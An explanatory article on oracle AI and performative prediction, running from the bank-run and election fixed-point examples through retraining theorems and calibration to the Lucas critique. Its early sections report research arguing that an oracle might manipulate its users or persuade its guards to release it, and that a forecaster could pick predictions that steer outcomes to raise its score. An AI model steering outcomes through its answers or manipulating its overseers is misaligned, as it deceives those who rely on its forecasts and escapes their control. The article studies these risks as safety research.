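# Can an AI oracle stay goal-free and accurate when people act on its predictions?

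## What is an oracle AI, and how can its answer change the outcome?

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machines. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Many of the questions are about the future, and the answer is then usually a probability, such as a 30 percent chance of a recession next year. AI safety researchers have discussed building such systems since at least 2012. They hoped that a system that never acts would need no goals of its own, and that removing the goals would remove much of the danger they expected from very capable AI.

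An oracle's answer can change the outcome because people act on it. For example, a recession forecast can lead firms to cut investment, which can help cause the recession. An oracle can therefore be right either because its answer describes the world well or because people's responses to the answer make it true.

### The proposal to build AI that only answers

The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an early detailed treatment, defines an oracle as an AI whose only action in the world is to answer questions. It discusses ways to control an oracle, including physical confinement, as well as the risk that the oracle would persuade its guards to release it and which questions are safe to ask. It concludes that an oracle might be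 safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main argument for expecting an oracle to be safer than an agent is that a system that isn't trying to bring about any outcome has no use for subgoals such as staying switched on or gaining power. An agent, in this literature, is a system that plans and acts to bring about some outcome. A capable agent tends to acquire these subgoals whatever its original goal was, because they help with almost anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of theoretical work for the view that such subgoals follow nearly universally from goal-directed optimisation.

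*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, who decides whether to act on its answers. The paper is mostly about narrow oracles for mathematics, where this arrangement works fairly well because reading a proof does not change whether the theorem is true. But a prediction about what people will do can change what they do.

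*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers, and that a highly intelligent oracle might be very good at it. The paper proposes two remedies: an oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, and an oracle that can pass on only a small amount of information.

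Much of this earlier work imagined a finished superintelligence, perhaps with goals already in place, that its keepers had to contain. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 begin with training instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It is designed to explain what it observes, and they argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added the term "disinterested" for a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The plan is to train the system so that it is very unlikely to form preferences, which would greatly reduce the need for containment.

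Even in the most recent version of the idea, the oracle's predictions would influence decisions. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper from September, gives the Scientist AI predictor the job of supervising AI agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate what is likely to follow, and a person or system would use that forecast to decide whether to approve the patch.

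### How a forecast can bring down a bank

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it cannot pay all its depositors on the same day. Depositors who expect others to withdraw therefore have good reason to withdraw first. A high published probability leads depositors to withdraw, and the bank may fail even if its loans were sound, though the AI has only answered a question.

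Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on this case. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing 30 percent leads to a chance of about 25 percent, and announcing 80 percent leads to about 82 percent. The function f is a *reaction function*, which gives the outcome or probability that would follow each prediction the forecaster could announce.

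A *fixed point* is a prediction that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Here 60 percent is a fixed point, because announcing it produces a chance of exactly 60 percent. A continuous reaction function always has at least one fixed point, and this one also has them at 10 percent and 90 percent. The newspaper could therefore print any of these three numbers and be correct, and the state of the bank does not determine which one it prints.

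A prediction is *performative* if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) uses the word for predictive systems that push the world towards some outcomes at the expense of others, and argues that this places new responsibilities on those who develop, regulate and deploy them. A *self-fulfilling* prediction makes the predicted event more likely, as when a warning of a bank run starts one. A *self-defeating* prediction makes it less likely, as when the central bank responds to the same warning by lending the bank enough cash to pay everyone, which reassures depositors and prevents the run.

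Self-defeating forecasts can be valuable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want its predictions to help prevent what they describe. A warning that prevents a disaster has served its purpose, but it counts as a wrong prediction, so anyone who judges an oracle only by its accuracy record will rate it lower for giving that warning.

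Some authors, including Oesterheld and colleagues, use "self-fulfilling" for two different things: predictions that make the predicted event more likely, and fixed points, where the announced probability matches the resulting one. Announcing an 80 percent chance of a bank run frightens depositors and makes a run far more likely than announcing 10 percent would, but 80 percent is not a fixed point because the resulting chance is 82 percent.

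The usual way to reward an oracle for accuracy is a *proper scoring rule*, which scores probabilities so that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe, provided the prediction does not influence the outcome. The penalty under one such rule is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 from announcing 70 percent, and 0.25 from announcing either 50 or 90 percent.

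The proviso about influence matters because depositors, unlike rain, respond to forecasts. A forecaster can therefore also improve its score by *steering*, which means gaining accuracy by moving the outcome instead of describing it better. Suppose that announcing a 60 percent chance of a bank run would prove accurate, and so would announcing 90 percent. A forecaster that chooses 90 because a nearly certain run is easier to score well on is steering. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Harford (2026) relays a blunt version of the idea from Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prediction and power. As she puts it, a forecaster who wants to be certain of a person's location the next day can "make them be there".

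### Accuracy, influence and goal-freedom

People discussing oracles often confuse three properties of an answer: being accurate after people have read it, having no influence on the outcome, and not being chosen for its influence. *Goal-free* refers only to the third. A predictor is goal-free, or disinterested, if nothing in the process that produces its answers favours an answer because of the effects it will have on the world.

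In the bank example, an accurate and influential forecast can come from an AI with or without a goal. Suppose newspapers in two similar towns each print a 90 percent chance of a run, and the chance in each town is then 90 percent. One paper's AI searched all the figures it could print and chose one that would make the result nearly certain. The other's AI reached 90 percent from past bank failures, including how depositors behaved in them, without giving any weight to what the headline would do. Only the second forecast is goal-free, and inspecting the forecasts or the outcomes would not reveal the difference, which lies in how each system came to its number.

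Goal-freedom does not guarantee accuracy either. An AI that estimates the chance of a bank run from the bank's accounts, ignoring how readers will react to its forecast, might predict 30 percent. If the chance drops to about 25 percent once depositors read the forecast, the AI is off by about five points because it ignored their reaction, not because it has hidden aims.

An oracle can have goals even if its answers cannot affect what they describe. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, Rubi and Johannes give the example of someone asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The reply cannot affect the fictional fight, but the person may still choose it for its effect on friends in the room. Similarly, an oracle that answers questions about an imaginary world could choose its answers for their effects on the real one.

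Rubi and Johannes want an oracle to be consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing which prediction to make. Their strict definition requires it to ignore any connection between its picture of the world and its own answer. Bengio and colleagues set a weaker requirement. Their predictor may model the effects of its published answers, and may report them if asked, as long as those effects play no part in selecting what it reports. For example, it could tell the newspaper's editor that printing 30 percent would lead to a 25 percent chance of a run. The weaker requirement looks more useful, since an editor would want to know this before printing. It is also harder to check, because a system that can predict the effects of its answers has the knowledge it would need to steer the outcome.

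A goal-free predictor can still do harm. An honest forecast can cause a run on a sound bank, and a malicious owner can time the forecast's release to do damage. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only harm that arises from implicit goals in the predictor itself. It excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

### Forecasts with readers

Economics can help with this problem. Firms, savers and governments have long read economists' forecasts of prices, output and bank failures, and those forecasts describe the behaviour of these same readers. Economists therefore had to work out what a correct public forecast could be, with real policies at stake.

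The matter was fairly hypothetical for AI until recently, because few people had reason to trust a machine's forecast over a good human one. That changed within about eighteen months. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Cup open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) published the standings for 20 August 2026, when the summer contest was still running and a bot led with about 661 points to the best human's 621. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gave the Cup as one of two examples of AI forecasters equalling or beating top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

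A separate Metaculus comparison pits ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals finished the summer round ahead by 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that it could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

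ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of prediction), supports the same conclusion. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8, both far below a perfect score. He warns that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

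Contest results are weak evidence about the bank case, because a tournament entry presumably has few readers who could change the result. Future forecasts may have more such readers. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters remove most of that expense and delay, so ministries, banks and newspapers will soon be able to get top-quality forecasts for ordinary decisions, which they could never do before. They will ask for these forecasts because they intend to act on them.

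## Can a prediction that people act on still come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, explains his reasoning. A forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the outcome. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem.

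Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to the end of the line, he will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on the train, and the reasoning continues without end. If a newspaper predicted where Holmes would get off and both men read it, Moriarty would go to the predicted station and Holmes would choose the other one. The prediction would be wrong whichever station the newspaper named.

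Some public predictions are therefore bound to fail. Morgenstern made a much broader claim, which Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, disproved in 1954.

### The argument of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events because they are kept secret, from public ones, which can change what people do. They asked whether someone who could predict correctly in private could also do so in public, after allowing for the public's reaction. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the forecast.

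Simon studied elections, where a poll can produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters join the expected winner, or an underdog effect, in which they move to the expected loser. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote without a published forecast, but loses 2 points for every 10 points a published forecast puts her above 50. Announcing 60 percent would give her 58, so a prediction that would have been correct if kept private becomes wrong when published. But announcing 58.3 percent would give her 58.3 percent, which makes that number a fixed point.

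Simon's argument that such a number exists can be drawn inside a square. The horizontal axis shows the vote share that the pollster announces, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis shows the share that the candidate then gets. The two shares are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Suppose the reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the result cannot be below 0 percent, and ends on or below it, because the result cannot be above 100 percent. The line therefore has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the candidate gets the share that the pollster announced.

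In symbols, if R(x) is the result of announcing x, then R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. If R is continuous, R(x) − x must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The argument requires the outcome to lie within a bounded range and the reaction function to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. No election strictly meets the second condition, because votes come in whole numbers, but this matters little if the jumps are small. When the largest jump is one vote in a million, some forecast is correct to within one vote in a million. A large jump can leave no forecast close to correct, as in the traffic example below.

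Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. This seems too optimistic, because they proved that a correct public forecast exists without showing forecasters a practical way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the polling example react only half as strongly because many distrust the pollster, the correct announcement moves from 58.3 to 59.1 percent, so a pollster that misjudges its own credibility will announce the wrong figure.

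How serious this problem is depends on who hears the prediction. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He assumes that people revise their expectations after each error. If the group includes a good share of hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If almost everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast. A forecast that everyone in such a group believes can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible.

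Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question from a single market to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

### Rational expectations

In Grunberg and Modigliani's account, a forecaster has to find the fixed point and announce it. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that markets are usually close to it already. He hypothesized that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations rational. If the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by holding inventories of the good, running a firm or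 selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear only when firms' expectations, taken together, match the theory.

Muth worked this out for a crop that takes a season to grow and that nobody can store. Farmers plant according to the price they expect. If they expect a high price they plant a lot, and the large harvest then sells for a low price. Suppose the price in dollars is

price = 6 − 0.5 × forecast,

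where every farmer believes the forecast. A forecast of 6 dollars leads to a price of 3, and a forecast of 2 leads to a price of 5. Only a forecast of 4 comes true, because 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. In Muth's terms, 4 dollars is the rational expectation. He found it in the same way, by writing the price as a function of the expected price and then requiring the two to agree on average. The 0.5 corresponds to a ratio in his equations: how strongly supply responds to the expected price, divided by how strongly demand responds to the actual price.

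Muth concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it contained inside information. For example, farmers who already expect a price of 4 dollars learn nothing from a forecast of 4 dollars.

He allowed individual expectations to scatter around the right value, and he did not claim that farmers solve equations to form them. He argued that the scatter hardly matters in the aggregate as long as firms' errors are not strongly correlated with each other. As support, he cited studies of expectations data in which an industry's average expectation was more accurate than naive models and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations.

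The condition about correlated errors matters for an oracle with many readers. If every farmer replaces a private guess with the same published number, they all share any mistake in it, and their errors no longer average out. Muth's conclusion also excludes forecasts that contain information the market lacks, which is what people would consult a very capable oracle to get. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect that an oracle's forecasts would leave the economy unchanged.

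### Getting there by correcting errors

A forecaster who knows the equation for the crop price can solve it and announce 4 dollars. Without the equation, a forecaster might use last season's price as this season's forecast. Whether repeating this leads to an accurate forecast depends on how strongly farmers react. The table shows the results for the market above and for one where price = 6 − 1.5 × forecast, in which farmers react three times as strongly.

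| Season | Forecast, weak reaction | Price | Forecast, strong reaction | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 0.38 | 5.44 |

With the weak reaction, each forecast is half as far from 4 dollars as the one before, on the opposite side, so the forecasts settle at 4 dollars. With the strong reaction, a correct forecast also exists, at 2.40 dollars. The first forecast is only 60 cents away from it, but each later forecast is one and a half times as far away as the one before. By season 5 the equation gives a negative price, so a real market would have hit some limit by then.

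In the market with the strong reaction, a forecaster can still succeed by announcing the average of all past prices instead of the latest one. If its first forecast is 3 dollars, the next ones are 1.50, 2.63, 2.44 and 2.41, and they settle at 2.40. Each new price has less weight in the average as prices accumulate, so the forecaster stops overshooting.

### When the reaction jumps

Sometimes no correct forecast exists, however long the oracle looks for one. Suppose a navigation app announces each morning the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, drivers take the bridge as usual and the chance of a jam is 90 percent. If the forecast is above 50 percent, most drivers go another way and the chance is 10 percent.

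No forecast is right, because any number up to 50 is at least 40 points too low and any number above 50 is more than 40 points too high. The graph of outcomes jumps at 50 percent, so it never touches the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. An app that corrected itself each day would alternate between 90 and 10 forever.

The app can do better by tossing a coin each morning and announcing 50 percent on heads and 50.1 percent on tails. Over many mornings, the average forecast is 50.05 percent and jams occur on half the days. The app's designers can make the remaining gap as small as they like by choosing two numbers that are closer together. Holmes can also toss a coin, since Moriarty cannot anticipate the result.

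However, the app is accurate only if its forecasts of 50 percent and 50.1 percent are counted together, so that their errors cancel. On mornings when it announces 50 percent, a jam follows nine times out of ten, but when it announces 50.1 percent, a jam follows only one time out of ten. A driver who recorded the forecasts to one decimal place would find both wrong by about 40 points, in opposite directions.

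Jumps like this are common where people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Two students with nearly identical predictions can then get different treatment, so their real chances of graduating differ.

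### Retraining a model on data that it has changed

The economists of 1954 and 1961 considered one public number, such as a price or a vote share. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person or case, and its owner usually updates it by training it again on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, gives conditions under which this retraining settles on a stable model. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges high interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then trains its next model on data that the last one helped to create.

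They defined two ways a model can be good under these conditions. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have done better on the data that using it produced. Retraining it on that data gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss, or average penalty for errors, when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

A stable forecast, one that matches the chance it produces, doesn't always have the lowest expected penalty. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the announced probability. Announcing 75 percent is stable because it produces a chance of exactly 75 percent, and its expected squared penalty is 0.1875. Announcing 83 percent produces a chance of only about 77 percent, yet the expected penalty falls to about 0.183.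 A forecaster minimizing the penalty would therefore knowingly overstate the chance of heads, because making the coin more predictable reduces the penalty by more than the overstatement adds.

The retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining always reaches a stable model, and only one such model exists:

ε < γ / β.

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the world reacts to a change in the model. If two models differ by some distance in their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the data that result from using them differ by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between the two data sets by the "earth mover's distance", which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one set into the other.

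The other two quantities describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl with the model's parameters along the ground and the best model at the bottom. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere. The flatter the bowl, the further a slight tilt can move its lowest point. The *smoothness* β limits how much the bowl tilts when the data change. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.

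Together, these give an outline of the proof. Take two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two resulting bowls differ by at most βεd. Since each bowl has a curvature of at least γ, their lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

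The crop market is a special case. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, and the sensitivity is the number multiplying the forecast. The condition holds when that number is 0.5, and the error halves each season, as in the table, but the condition fails when the number is 1.5. The bank in the newspaper example has three fixed points, so its reaction function must also violate the condition.

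Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the world reacts to the predictions. In their example, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve, so the best parameter is always at one end of the allowed range. Even the slightest reaction in the data reverses the line's slope, and retraining jumps between the two ends forever.

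A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) proves that retraining can still converge for such losses under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond to the model. The failure in the original theorem therefore depends partly on how one measures that response.

Strong reactions are harder to deal with. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that when εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model by any method, not just retraining, is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, and nobody expects an efficient algorithm for that. The problem remains hard when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, as in the crop market. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect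 one another. The equation for a single price is easy to solve, but an oracle that forecasts thousands of linked prices may be unable to find a correct set of forecasts in a reasonable time, even if one exists.

Farina and Perdomo got around this obstacle by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The owner retrains on the whole history of data, as the patient crop forecaster did, keeps every model, and picks one at random for each new prediction. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, even if their reactions jump, provided the learning method has "no regret". A method has no regret if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Many standard training methods have this property for convex losses. In a case much like the traffic jam, where ordinary retraining alternates forever, the mixture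 concentrates just below the point where the reaction jumps.

Owners often test a model on a few users before releasing it to everyone, but a model that looks accurate in the trial can fail on release. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that its makers test in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users act in ways that make the predictions come true, and the wider population then acts in ways that make them false. In their analysis, the error has an upper limit that depends on the size of the trial and on how many of its users changed their behaviour. The more the predictions change people's behaviour, the higher this limit is.

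### Calibrated forecasts that tell people nothing

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it says they will, for example on 70 percent of the days when it announces a 70 percent chance. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) took up Morgenstern's question in terms of calibration and proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions for any reaction function, even a discontinuous one. The proof requires only that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that predictions affect people's outcomes but not the characteristics the forecaster predicts from, such as age or medical history.

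One algorithm that Perdomo uses, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, illustrates how this is possible. Before each forecast, it adds up its past errors for each number it could announce, giving the most weight to errors from forecasts close to that number. A positive total means that events happened more often than it forecast near that number, and a negative total means they happened less often. The algorithm then announces a number where the total is zero, so no existing bias can grow, whatever happens next. If there is no such number, it announces 0 or 100 percent, whichever ensures that the next error can only reduce the bias. For the traffic jam, its forecasts would end up hovering around 50 percent.

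Perdomo turns the resulting sequence of forecasts into one predictor by picking at random among the rules the algorithm used. The calibration error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. This is about as fast as in ordinary forecasting, where predictions don't affect the outcome. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown only that a correct forecast exists when reactions are continuous. Perdomo's theorem also covers discontinuous reactions and gives a method for building the predictor.

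Yet the forecasts can be useless, as Perdomo shows with a small construction. There is a single yes-or-no event, and the forecaster has no information about it. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the chance of the event becomes

- p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less
- p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5.

Announcing 30 percent makes the event's chance 31 percent, and announcing 80 percent makes it 79 percent. No announcement is exactly right, because the reaction function jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 50 percent. As with the traffic jam, the forecaster can be calibrated by choosing at random, with equal odds, between 50 percent and a number very slightly above it. The event then happens about half the time, which matches the average forecast.

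Such a forecaster always announces roughly 50 percent, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared penalty is 0.25, the worst that any announcement can produce here. If it announced 0 percent instead, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and the expected penalty would be 0.01. Announcing 100 percent would also give a penalty of 0.01, so the calibrated forecaster's penalty is twenty-five times as large as the penalty for either extreme.

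Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) had already found something similar for retraining. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, they constructed cases where the only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is judged on the data it produces. In one case, this happens when the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is guaranteed to converge in that range, so it reliably leads to the worst model. Stability is therefore not always a reasonable substitute for optimality, although Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the world reacts weakly.

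The guarantee of calibration is also weaker than it sounds when the reaction function jumps. In the construction, Perdomo's result covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly equally. A check that separated 50 percent from the forecast just above it would show a harmless error of one point on each side. For the traffic jam, such a check would show errors of 40 points, yet the forecaster would still pass every check the result covers.

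Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them, which follows if people want only a low penalty from a forecast. But suppose the event in his construction is a bank run. Any number the newspaper prints will be within about one point of the truth, so honesty hardly restricts which number it can print. The squared penalty is lowest at 0 and 100 percent and is the same at both, although printing 0 percent would almost certainly save the bank and printing 100 percent would almost certainly destroy it.

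## Why do forecasts drawn from past behaviour fail when policy changes?

By the early 1970s, economists were using large econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to economic data, to compare proposed government policies. They estimated how spending, investment and prices had moved with taxes and interest rates in the past, then used those estimates to calculate what a new policy would do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such a calculation is no use for predicting a policy's effects, however well the model has forecast so far. People's past behaviour depended on the policy they expected at the time, and they will behave differently once they expect another one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any oracle that learns from past data and then advises someone on what to change.

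### The argument step by step

Lucas wrote the standard method as a single equation:

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, shocks).

The state of the economy includes things like output and prices. The policy is whatever the government controls, such as tax rates, and the shocks are random. Economists estimate the coefficients θ from past data. One example is how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. To compare two policies, an economist runs the equation forward under each, using the same θ.

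The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when the policy changes. But θ summarises people's decisions about how much to save, invest or charge, and those decisions depend on what people expect. Their expectations depend on the *policy rule*, the regular way the government responds to circumstances. A firm will borrow more cautiously if it knows that the central bank raises interest rates sharply whenever inflation picks up. If the central bank stops doing this, firms will eventually notice and borrow differently, and the coefficients that described their borrowing will change.

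Lucas therefore wrote θ as a function of the policy rule. Economists call a model that ignores this dependence *reduced-form*, because it records correlations without separating people's behaviour from the policy they were responding to.

The standard method assumes that people's expectations would stay the same however much the government's behaviour changed. That is a much stranger assumption than that people work out a new policy instantly, which Lucas's argument doesn't require and which he said explicitly he wasn't assuming.

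Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. But he noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted an equation's constant whenever its recent errors all went the same way. These habits kept the forecasts accurate while the coefficients drifted. A good forecasting record was therefore no evidence that the same model could predict the effects of a new policy.

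### A tax credit that firms expect to end

One of Lucas's cases is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments wanted to offer such credits temporarily so that firms would invest sooner. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax policies affect investment, in work that Lucas considered as good as any of its kind. Their method assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent.

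Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and a depreciation rate of 15 percent, so owning the machine for a year costs 29 dollars. A permanent credit of 10 percent lowers the price to 90 dollars and the yearly cost to 26.10 dollars.

Now suppose the credit is available only this year. The firm pays 90 dollars for the machine and 12.60 for the capital. At the end of the year it still has 85 percent of a machine, worth 85 dollars because new ones cost 100 again. The year's cost is only 17.60.

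Expectations also matter in years without a credit. A firm that buys at full price risks a loss if the credit returns next year and makes new machines cheaper. The table applies Lucas's formula to this machine under three expectations.

| What firms expect of the credit | Yearly cost without it | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare, but permanent once granted | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
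| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the extra equipment that firms want is proportional to the saving. Switching on the credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would give in the second case, and about 7 times in the third. Lucas thought the factor of 4.5 would be somewhat smaller in practice, because he had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. The standard method greatly understates the policy's effect here, so the critique is not an argument that policy never works.

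### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve linking low unemployment to fast-rising wages in British data from 1861 to 1913. Later economists related unemployment or output to price inflation, and the major econometric models came to imply that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

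Suppose the true relationship is

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

The *output gap* is the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level. In Lucas's version, producers see the price of their own goods rise before they know what is happening to prices in general. They take part of the rise as a sign of strong demand for those goods, so they produce more. A rise they expected does not lead them to produce more.

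If inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, people expect 2 percent. An economist who fits a line to the data from those years will find

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

According to this line, inflation of 6 percent would bring an output gap of +2. Suppose the government therefore keeps inflation at about 6 percent. Once people expect 6 percent, the average gap falls to 0 and the fitted constant moves from −1 to −3.

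| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Actual gap | Gap on the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6% | 5% | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 6% | 6% | 0 | +2 |
| 6% | 7% | +0.5 | +2.5 |

The policy seems to work in the first year. People still expect 2 percent inflation, so inflation of 6 percent does produce a gap of +2. Lucas observed that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time, but not the later shift in the curve.

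Retraining the model on new data would not correct the mistake. The new line, with a constant of −3, is accurate as long as people expect 6 percent inflation, but it implies that raising inflation to 10 percent would bring a gap of +2. A government that trusted each new line could keep raising inflation and get only a brief boom each time.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, it depends on how much of the variation in prices is specific to each market and how much is common to all. If the two kinds of variation have equal variance, producers treat half of an unexpected price rise as specific to their own goods. If policy triples the variance of the general price level, they treat only a quarter of such a rise that way, and the slope halves.

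Economists tried to test whether the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was permanent by adding past inflation to their equations as a stand-in for expected inflation. If there were no permanent trade-off, they reasoned, the coefficients on past inflation would add up to 1. Robert Gordon found a sum of 0.45 in 1970 and took it as support for a lasting trade-off, according to the review *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026). Thomas Sargent showed in 1971 why this didn't follow. If inflation has usually fallen back after rising, sensible people will expect only part of any rise to last, and the sum will be below 1 even if the trade-off is temporary. If a new policy kept inflation permanently higher, they would learn to expect the whole rise to last.

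### Changing the rule and announcing a forecast

The Lucas critique differs from performative prediction, where announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event. Lucas was concerned with changes in the policy rule, which can make a forecast wrong even if nobody has announced it. If an economist had kept the old Phillips curve secret, it would still have been wrong once people expected 6 percent inflation. A performative effect needs an announcement but no change of policy, as when a newspaper's forecast starts a bank run while the government and the central bank keep their policies the same.

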